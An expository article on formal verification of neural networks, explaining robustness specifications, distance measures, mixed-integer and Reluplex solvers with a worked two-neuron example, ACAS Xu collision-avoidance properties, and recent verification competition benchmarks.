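# Formal verification of neural networks: what can be proved about robustness, and the 2019 AAAI symposium

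## Neural networks, properties and proofs

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some set. The property may be that no small change to a photograph alters the label a network assigns to it, or that a collision-avoidance system never tells a drone to hold its course when another aircraft is close ahead. Testing the network on examples cannot prove such a property, because the set of inputs is infinite or much too large to list. Much of the field consists of adapting methods that computer scientists have long used to prove things about ordinary software. This is not straightforward, because a programmer can usually read a program and explain why it works, whereas a network's behaviour comes from training and depends on thousands or millions of numbers from which a reader can learn very little.

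### What a trained network computes

Verification starts after training, when the network no longer changes. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) treat the trained network as a function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels enters as 784 numbers. A classifier returns one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

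The computation runs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values of the preceding layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a fixed number called its bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_i contains the values of the layer's neurons, W_i is its table of weights and B_i contains its biases. Classifiers usually omit the ReLU from the last layer so that scores can be negative.

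All of this is school arithmetic, but *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that it can be very hard to verify that a particular network satisfies a given property. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either active (its sum is positive) or inactive (it outputs zero). As long as no ReLU changes state, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. When a ReLU switches, the network follows a different linear function. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of ReLUs.

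The running example for the methods in later sections is a network with two hidden neurons, which is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Of the two classes, A always scores 2.5 and B scores y = h1 + h2. At the input (0.5, 0.2), h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.3, so B scores 1 and the network predicts A.

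### Stating what it should do

A specification pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the input condition holds. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a network that guides an autonomous system. The input condition describes the situations in which the system is near an obstacle, and the output condition rules out the action that would cause a collision. Pulina and Tacchella used a simpler form in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), where they called a network safe if every admissible input gives an output between two fixed thresholds. They had in mind limits such as the reach of an industrial robot arm, or the smallest and largest doses of a drug that a patient may receive.

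Specifications of this kind exist where engineers can define failure in numbers, which they mostly cannot do for image recognition. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a car", and Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classification therefore has no formal specification in the usual sense; ideally, the network would agree with a human observer. They instead take one image, define a small region around it in which any person would give the same answer, and require the network to give a single answer throughout that region. This requirement, called local robustness, has several variants, which the next section sets out.

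The specification for the running example has the same form. The input condition is that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and the output condition is that y stays below 2.5. At the centre, (0, 0), B scores zero and the network predicts A. The specification therefore means that the prediction stays A under any change of up to 1 in each coordinate, which is usually described as A being robust at radius 1 around (0, 0). The margin is A's lead over B, 2.5 − y, and the specification holds if the margin is positive everywhere in the square.

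### Searching for a counterexample

The standard way to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs is to search for a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition but violates the output condition. The verifier writes the input condition, the network's arithmetic and the negation of the output condition as a list of constraints, then searches for values that satisfy all of them at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. Urban's lecture slides, *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, give this procedure for all methods that rely on constraint solvers.

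The constraints describe a violation of the property, so "satisfiable" means that a violation exists and the property is false. "Unsatisfiable" means that a violation is impossible, so the property is proved.

For the running example the verifier has to find x1 and x2 in the square with y ≥ 2.5. There are four cases, according to which ReLUs are active:

- If both are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
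- If only the first is active, y = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x1 − x2, with the same limit.
- If neither is active, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, the constraints are unsatisfiable, and A is robust at radius 1. Along the whole edge of the square where x1 = 1, both ReLUs contribute and y equals 2, so the smallest margin is exactly 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Later sections compare the results of approximate methods with this margin.

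If A's constant score is 1.5 instead of 2.5 and everything else stays the same, then at the input (1, 0) both hidden neurons output 1 and B's score is 2, which is 0.5 higher than A's. The constraints are therefore satisfiable, and (1, 0) is a counterexample.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. An answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be confirmed as quickly, so the user must either trust the verifier or have it produce a proof that another program can check.

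A counterexample also leaves open whether the network or the specification is at fault. Katz and colleagues found both cases in networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated it. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property had not allowed for that. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement between one network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

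### Testing, attack and proof

Testing means running the network on a finite number of inputs and checking the results. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that even this many tests cannot show that a network with continuously varying inputs has no faults. The running example supports their point. If A's constant is changed to 1.99, the property becomes false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about one four-hundredth of the square, in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1. A hundred inputs drawn at random would all miss the strip more than three times in four.

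With hundreds of inputs instead of two, the bad regions can be far harder to hit by chance and still lie right next to ordinary data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs adversarial examples and compared two ways of distorting images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Distortions computed to cause errors, with roughly one-sixteenth of the noise's strength, reduced accuracy to zero.

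Computing such a distortion is an adversarial attack, a directed search for a bad input. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation procedure that balances the size of the change against the network's error. For every network and sample they tried, it found a misclassified image that a person could barely distinguish from the original.

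A successful attack refutes robustness, but a failed one establishes very little. In the running example, with the constant again at 1.99, suppose an attack moves in whatever direction raises y. If it starts from (0.5, 0), it reaches the edge and finds a counterexample. If it starts from (−0.5, 0), it cannot make progress, because both ReLUs are inactive there and y is flat at zero in every direction. A quarter of the square is flat in this way. Practical attacks restart from many points and use cleverer searches, but a failure may still only mean that the search was weak. Katz (2018), in *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, describes the resulting pattern, in which a defence holds up against existing attacks until somebody devises a new one that breaks it.

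A proof covers every input in the region, including those that testing and attacks would miss. It requires much more computation than testing, and it guarantees only that the stated output condition holds within the stated region.

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 experiment is an early example of how much test results and guarantees can differ. They trained a small network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the origin, and the network was accurate by ordinary standards, with a typical error of 0.024 metres on held-out examples. Their verifier nevertheless found joint angles for which the network predicted a position beyond 0.55 metres. The tightest range it could prove was 0.575 metres in either direction, about 64 per cent wider than the range they wanted.

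### Sound and complete

Two words describe how far a verifier's answers can be relied on. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts, one way or the other. (Katz and colleagues use "sound" a little more strictly: for them an answer of "satisfiable" must be correct as well.)

Soundness is what matters for assurance, since a "proved" result that might be wrong is worth little more than a passed test. Completeness is desirable, but it guarantees an answer only given enough time, which may be more than is available. The algorithm of Katz and colleagues is complete in theory, but in their experiments it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for one property, and on the only network to which another property applied.

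AI2, a tool that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, is sound but incomplete. It is one of the methods that Urban describes as working forwards from the input condition. The tool encloses all the permitted inputs in a simple geometric shape, then computes, layer by layer, a further shape that encloses everything the network could produce from them. If the final shape lies entirely within the permitted outputs, so do the real outputs, and the property holds. If part of the shape falls outside, the tool raises an alarm, which may be false because that part may contain only values that the network never produces. According to Urban, incomplete methods can handle large networks but raise false alarms, while complete methods avoid false alarms but do not scale.

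### The field before 2018

Leofante and colleagues date the first attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, with avionics as the main motive. A 2003 literature survey concluded that neural networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software, according to decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). Pulina and Tacchella believed their 2010 paper to be the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of its kind. Their network had three hidden neurons with smooth activation functions, which they replaced with coarse interval approximations. When the approximation produced a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined it and tried again. Follow-up work reached about 20 hidden neurons. Szegedy and colleagues' discovery of adversarial examples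 in 2013 revived the subject, and theorists are still working to explain them, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Two papers at the 2017 conference on Computer Aided Verification then dealt with much larger networks. Huang and colleagues divided the region around an image into finitely many steps and searched it exhaustively, layer by layer, on networks that included classifiers of photographs into 1,000 classes. Their guarantee is complete only if the steps are fine enough that no change of class occurs between them. Katz and colleagues objected to that assumption, and their own solver, Reluplex, avoided it by reasoning about the ReLUs directly, though on networks with only 300 of them. By March 2019 the subject had its own symposium at Stanford.

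## Robustness as a property to prove

A network is locally robust at an input x0 if it predicts the same class for every input within a perturbation radius ε of x0, under a chosen measure of distance. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives an early statement of the goal, which is to prove that small perturbations of a correctly classified input cannot make a network misclassify it. Some definitions don't require the prediction at x0 to be correct. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the prediction at each nearby input only with the network's own prediction at x0. Under that definition, a network that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" is robust at that photograph if it also labels every image within ε of it "dog".

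In symbols, let c be the class that the network predicts at x0 and f_j(x) the score of class j at x. The property holds if

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x within ε of x0.

The verifier therefore has to show that the smallest margin in the region is positive.

### Distances and the radius

Most specifications use one of three distances. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ, though for colour images researchers usually count pixels instead of coordinates. The inputs within ε of x0 form a "ball", although an L∞ ball is a box. The square in the running example is the L∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0).

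The choice matters even for two neurons. At the input (0, 0.5), class B scores 0.5 and class A scores 2.5, and the worst case nearby depends on the distance:

| Distance and radius | Inputs allowed | Highest score of B | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.5 | a square of side 1 | 1.5, at (0.5, 1) | 1 |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | a disc of diameter 1 | about 1.21, at (0.35, 0.85) | about 1.29 |
| L0, ε = 1 | either coordinate alone takes any value from −1 to 1 | 2, at (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |

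For images the most common choice is L∞, with a radius such as 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive that number divided by 255. A radius of 8/255, about 0.03, lets the red, green and blue values of every pixel all change at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 colour values. With 17 whole-number choices for each, the ball contains roughly 10^3780 images that a file could store (somewhat fewer if some values are close to 0 or 255), and a proof covers all of them and the fractional values in between. Radii vary in the annual verifiers' competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes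 image benchmarks at 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and one for traffic signs with radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps.

Under L2, moving all 3,072 colour values by 8 steps is a change of length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, whereas taking one value from zero to full strength is a change of length 1. An L2 ball of radius 1 therefore allows the second change but not the first, although most people would find neither important.

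L0 suits an attacker who can alter only a few pixels but can change them to any value. The resulting region is hard to handle because the verifier has to allow for every choice of pixels. For five pixels in a 28 by 28 image, *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of choices at about 2.4 trillion. Its verifier groups the choices so that one bound can settle many of them together. At five pixels it proved robustness for 87.2 per cent of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9 per cent on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5 and 61.4 per cent for the strongest earlier tool. One competition benchmark avoids the combinatorial problem because its proposer picked the pixels to perturb at random beforehand, from a single pixel up to the whole image. Once the pixels are fixed, the region is an ordinary box.

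### Why stability became the default

Robustness became the usual property to verify in image classifiers largely because it can be precisely defined, unlike what makes an image a cat. Yang and Rinard (2019) observed that most verification work on perception tasks had focused on robustness, and that there was no systematic way to specify, let alone verify, that a network is correct over a whole region of inputs.

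Robustness specifications are also easy to write. A short script can turn every image in a labelled test set into a specification. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark consists of 200 specifications made this way from randomly selected test images. By contrast, the ACAS Xu benchmark still relies on its ten original handwritten properties. The form of robustness specifications is convenient for verifiers too, since the input condition is a box and the output condition is a comparison of scores.

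All this assumes that everyone would give the same label to every input in the ball, and no verifier checks that assumption.

### Where the ball fits badly

Suppose a network inspects photographs of metal parts, and one photograph shows a hairline crack only 6 brightness steps darker than the metal around it. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around that photograph also contains the same picture with the crack painted out. If the network is proved robust on that ball, it gives the cracked part and the intact part the same label, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The verifier cannot detect this, so a person has to look at the photograph.

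At ε = 0.5 under L∞, any image can be changed to uniform mid-grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The network gives the grey image one label, so it cannot be robust at two images that it labels differently. More generally, if two inputs of different classes are a distance d apart under L∞ or L2, their balls touch when ε reaches d/2. At that radius or any larger one, the network cannot classify both inputs correctly and be robust at both.

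Balls can also exclude changes that should be harmless. Rotating a black-and-white picture of a road sign by five degrees doesn't change how people read it, but some pixels along the sign's edges go from black to white. That is an L∞ change of 1, about 32 times 8/255. An L∞ ball around the original picture needs a radius of 1 to include the rotated sign, and a ball that large includes every other image.

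Describing the change by its cause works better. For a rotation, the specification can require the network to give the rotated image the same label at every angle between −5 and 5 degrees. Only the angle varies, and it determines every pixel. The same approach works for changes in lighting, shifts of the camera and objects that move within a scene. Researchers call such changes semantic perturbations.

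### A common definition

The programme of the 2019 symposium, AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019), includes a talk by Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Sanjit Seshia and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, all from Berkeley, entitled "A General Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks". The written version, by Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treats the network as the system under verification, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification. The network fails at an input x if some x* meets three conditions:

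- Admissibility: x* belongs to a stated set of allowed inputs.
- Distance: a chosen measure of the difference between x and x* satisfies a constraint with parameter α, usually that it is at most α.
- Target behaviour: moving from x to x* changes what the network does by at least β, in a stated sense.

In the running example, the allowed set is the square, the measure is the L∞ distance from (0, 0), α is 1, and the target behaviour is that B scores at least as high as A. In the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, the allowed set contains all images with valid pixel values, the measure is L2, the target is one chosen wrong label, and the attacker looks for the smallest α that works. Other attacks keep α fixed and maximize β. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, adversarial examples are easier to find and harder to defend against.

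The definition extends the local one mainly by letting us choose the first two conditions. The allowed set can consist of rotated copies of x, which covers the case of the road sign, and the measure can compare scenes instead of pixels. Dreossi and colleagues take this furthest in a version where a renderer turns a description of a scene, such as the positions of its objects, into a picture. The attacker searches among these descriptions, and a failure means that the whole system violates its specification, whether or not the label changes.

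This vocabulary is useful for comparing papers that seem to be about different things, but it doesn't help in deciding which set and which measure are right for a given task, which was the difficulty with the faint crack. The definition is also explicitly local, since it concerns failure at one specific input.

### What two benchmarks actually specify

Semantic properties must be encoded in a form that a verifier can process, which in practice often means a box again. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition show how much this encoding can change a property.

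MetaRoom's networks sort pictures from cameras on indoor robots into 20 classes of object, and the question is whether the class stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The proposers could compute the picture from any nearby camera position using dense three-dimensional scans of rooms. Ladner and colleagues quote a shift of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, both smaller than the movements of any robot's camera.

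The specification also replaces the camera movement with a range for each pixel value. The proposers recorded the lowest and highest number that each value reaches while the camera moves, and the specification allows every combination within those limits. The real pictures form a curve, since only one number varies, but the box around them has up to 5,376 dimensions and consists almost entirely of pictures the camera could never take. A proof over the box covers the real pictures, but a counterexample may be a picture that corresponds to no camera position. The box also grows quickly with the movement, because edges in the picture cross from one pixel to the next, which is presumably part of the reason the movements are so small.

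safeNLP deals with language, where it is unclear even what counts as a small change. One of its two datasets contains questions users ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. The intended property is that rewording a sentence should not change its class. The proposers made variants of a sentence by altering characters and words, and had a language model paraphrase it. An existing network, Sentence-BERT, supplied the embeddings, which here represent each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The specification is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier must prove that a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, gives every point in the box the same class.

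A proof of this does not establish that the filter is robust to rewording. The box has about a billion corners, and probably very few of its points are embeddings of real sentences. Some of those sentences may have a different meaning. A user can also always find a rewording that the proposers did not generate, and its embedding may lie outside the box. The proof does not cover the much larger network that turns sentences into embeddings. The proposers also trained the classifier with attacks inside these same boxes, so a good result on them is partly due to that training. The benchmark is still useful, since a filter that is stable on such boxes is probably better than one that is not.

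### From one input to all of them

A local proof for one photograph does not apply to the next one. Requiring local robustness at every input in a region is too strict a remedy, because a network that predicts two classes in a connected region has a boundary between them, and inputs just on either side of it get different labels however small ε is. The running example passes this strict test on its square only because it never predicts B there. With A's constant set to 1.5, it predicts A at (0.749, 0) and B at (0.751, 0), which are only 0.002 apart. Real classes have such boundaries too. Some handwritten digits are halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a label that changes near them is not an error.

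One way to avoid this problem is to constrain the scores instead of the labels. In the definition that Fukuda and colleagues use, a network is globally robust for a given output, with parameters ε and δ, if that output differs by at most δ between any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate. In the running example, B's score changes by only 0.004 when the label flips at the boundary, so a network can meet this condition and still have two classes.

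A Lipschitz bound sets the same kind of requirement for all distances. It is a number K such that a score never changes by more than K times the distance between the inputs. B's score has K = 2 under L∞, because it rises fastest where both neurons are active and it equals 2·x1. The bound also proves local robustness. A's score is constant, so the margin has the same K, and at (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, the prediction holds at any radius below 2.5/2 = 1.25. This limit is exact if the inputs may leave the square, since the classes tie at (1.25, 0). At (−0.5, 0) the margin is also 2.5, so the bound gives the same radius, but the true limit is 1.5 because the score is flat around that point and the bound applies the steepest slope everywhere.

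In "Global Correctness for Neural Networks Image Classifiers", a talk in the last session that AAAI lists for the symposium, Nathanaël Fijalkow objected that people assert local robustness on a validation set, which is a finite collection of examples. He proposed replacing the validation set with a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and asserting robustness over the images it can produce. This extends the local definition to a very large and representative set of inputs, while leaving out the meaningless noise that makes up most of the space of possible images. The counterexamples are also realistic images, which makes them more useful to an engineer.

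A generator that can produce both a 4 and a 9, and that changes its output smoothly, can still produce the ambiguous digits in between. A workable property has to exclude these or tolerate a small probability of failure. The generator's quality also matters, because the proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce.

The idea is practical because a generator is itself a network, so an ordinary verifier can check the generator and classifier as one combined network, with the short list of numbers as the input. Two competition benchmarks have this form. In one, the generator applies a slanting distortion to handwritten digits before the classifier receives them. In the other, it draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the specification requires a second network's estimate of that distance to stay close to the request. The input to this second benchmark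 has five numbers, while the images have thousands.

Yang and Rinard propose a related scheme that aims to verify correctness itself. They describe a space of states of the world and how each state produces an observation, such as an image. The state determines the right answer, so a verifier can check whether the network's output stays within a tolerance of that answer over the whole region. This works for questions like "how far to the left of the centre line is the car?", but it is much harder to see what the space of states would be for "is this a cat?"

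### Comparing several runs of a network

A single input can refute local robustness, because the reference input is fixed, but refuting global robustness requires a pair of inputs. The verifier therefore has to analyze two runs of the same network together, which makes global robustness a relational property.

Monotonicity, another relational property, requires that an output never fall when a given input rises and all other inputs stay the same. Regulations impose this requirement in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. In the running example, B's score is monotone in x1 but not in x2, since raising x2 from −0.5 to 0 with x1 at 0 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is computationally as hard as checking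 robustness, so the same solvers apply. It also classifies individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar scores, as a Lipschitz condition and hence a form of global robustness. The 2026 competition included a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu with 50 instances. Its proposers wrote it in a new version of the VNN-LIB file format because the old version could not refer to two runs of one network.

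Analysing the two runs separately gives a much looser bound than tracking the differences between them. Suppose two inputs in the square of the running example differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. In each run B's score lies between 0 and 2, so the separate analyses only show that the scores differ by at most 2. Between the runs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the scores differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2. The bound of 0.4 is too high because the calculation ignores the fact that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both change by 0.2 for the same pair of inputs.

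An existing tool, RaVeN, works this way but with tighter bounds. Fukuda and colleagues added case splitting in their verifier, SABRE. When the bounds are too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and analyzes two cases separately, one where the neuron's value is larger in the first run and one where it is larger in the second. They tried both tools on 817 global robustness problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN alone settled 115 and SABRE a further 204, leaving 498 open, or about six in ten. Together, the tools settled the largest share on a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits, with 85 of 156 problems, compared with 109 of 230 on ACAS Xu. They settled the smallest share on CIFAR-10, with 33 of 158. All of these networks have fewer than 10,000 neurons.

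In one run on CIFAR-10, a variant that splits on the sign of a neuron's input outperformed SABRE. It settled 31 more problems than RaVeN, while SABRE settled 23 more. The variant's advantage came from the smallest perturbations, which the paper attributes to the network's many unstable neurons, meaning ReLUs that can be either active or inactive in the region.

These "global" results cover only a specified region of inputs. For ACAS Xu, the region comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. For the image networks, both images of a pair must lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of a single test image, and they may differ from each other by at most 1/256 to 3/256. So for images, the tools proved that the scores vary slowly inside a small box around one test image.

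## Exact solvers and why the problem is hard

The running example has two ReLUs and therefore four cases, which take a few lines to check. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive neurons. A complete verifier must account for all of them, but a single calculation can often rule out many at once. Exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming and on satisfiability modulo theories both work this way.

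### A ReLU as four inequalities

A linear program consists of linear equations and inequalities and a linear quantity to maximize or minimize. Solvers handle very large linear programs quickly, but a ReLU is not linear. Mixed-integer programming gets round this by adding variables that must be whole numbers. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU and h its output, and suppose that z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. An extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU:

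- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with the second, it forces h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality always holds, because z lies between l and u. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the same values of z and h as the real neuron. Only unstable neurons need the variable a. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron cannot switch, and a linear equation describes it.

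In the running example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. The upper limits on the first neuron are therefore h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1), and the second neuron has the same limits with its own variables. The solver maximizes y = h1 + h2 over the square.

It usually begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, so that a1 and a2 can take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, whose maximum is 3. One place where it occurs is (1, 0), with a1 = a2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, although the real network gives y = 2 there. A limit of 3 does not prove that y stays below 2.5, so the solver fixes a1 and tries again:

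- With a1 = 0, the maximum is 2, which closes this case whatever a2 is.
- With a1 = 1, the maximum is still 3, so the solver also fixes a2. Both values give a maximum of 2.

The solver proves the property with five linear programs and never has to check separately the two combinations in which the first neuron is inactive. This saves little with two neurons, but with 300, settling a case after ten splits avoids checking up to 2^290 combinations. The procedure is a form of branch and bound, which later verifiers run on graphics processors.

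Loose limits l and u can make the solver do much more work. Suppose an engineer sets them to −1,000 and 1,000 instead of computing them. The encoding is still exact, but the first linear program now gives a maximum of 1,001, the solver can no longer settle the case a1 = 0 without splitting it further, and it has to check all four combinations. The encoding also needs finite limits for every neuron, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that these are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verifiers' competition, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, but first computes tight limits by another method.

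### Reluplex, step by step

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines two programs. As Leofante and colleagues explain, the first treats each constraint as a statement that is either true or false and looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the logic of the problem. The second checks whether the arithmetic behind that combination is consistent. If not, it returns a reason, and the first program avoids every combination to which that reason applies.

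The straightforward way to encode a network for such a solver is to write each ReLU as an either-or statement. Katz and colleagues found that solvers then go through so many combinations that only very small networks are practical. Their solver, Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex"), delays the either-or choices as long as possible. It represents each neuron by two variables, z and h, and temporarily lets their values violate the ReLU relation.

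The search uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex assigns a value to every variable. When a value is outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other values so that all the equations remain true. Reluplex does the same and also corrects values that violate the ReLU function.

The version of the running example in which A always scores 1.5 shows the repairs at work. Reluplex would look for a point in the square with y ≥ 1.5, and might proceed as follows:

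1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises it to 1.5 and raises h1 to 1.5 to keep y = h1 + h2.
2. Every value is now in range, but the first ReLU is broken, because h1 is 1.5 and z1 is 0. The solver raises z1 to 1.5, which pushes x1 up to 1.5.
3. x1 may not exceed 1. The solver lowers it to 1 and raises x2 to 0.5, which leaves z1 at 1.5 and makes z2 equal to 0.5.
4. The second ReLU is broken, because z2 is 0.5 and h2 is 0. The solver raises h2 to 0.5, and y rises to 2.

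All constraints now hold, so the point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, where B scores 2 and A scores 1.5. The solver found this point without splitting any ReLU into cases.

With A's score at 2.5, the repairs cannot succeed. Suppose the solver reaches (1, 1), where z1 = 2 and z2 = 0. If h1 = 2, then y = 2.5 requires h2 = 0.5, which breaks the second ReLU. Lowering x2 to 0.5 raises z2 to 0.5 and repairs it, but z1 falls to 1.5 and the first ReLU breaks. Lowering h1 to 1.5 repairs the first ReLU but requires raising h2 to 1, which breaks the second again. The sums z1 and z2 always add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2, while h1 and h2 must add up to 2.5.

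Reluplex splits a ReLU into cases after repairing it five times, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. If the first neuron is inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 cannot exceed 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. If it is active, repairs may keep failing until the solver splits the second neuron, and then both cases contradict y ≥ 2.5. Since every branch fails, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends, because in the worst case the solver splits every ReLU and only linear programs remain.

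Two further techniques account for much of the solver's performance on larger networks. The solver keeps deriving tighter ranges for its variables, and a tighter range may show that a neuron cannot switch between active and inactive. On ACAS Xu, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. The solver also traces each contradiction to the splits that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and a contradiction depends only on the first five, it undoes the last three together without exploring their other branches.

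Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so the computer rounds each result. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee them. Later work on proof certificates addresses this weakness.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none. The commercial solver Gurobi, using a mixed-integer encoding, answered three queries within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. All eight queries had solutions,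 so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists. It probably also understates what mixed-integer programming can do, because the encoding used one very large constant in place of computed bounds.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is nearby. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it in the memory of certified avionics hardware. A set of neural networks that approximates the table needs less than three megabytes.

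There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers, 300 ReLUs in total, and five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

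The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the class with the highest.

One of the ten properties concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the drone. If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Another property requires one particular network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder 250 to 400 feet away approaches from the left.

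Neither property guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other. In the first, the aircraft would meet in less than a second if they were at the same height, yet the property only requires the network not to report the situation as clear. Checking whether the advice keeps aircraft apart requires analysing the network and the aircraft together.

Katz and colleagues reported these results for seven of the properties:

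| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
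| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
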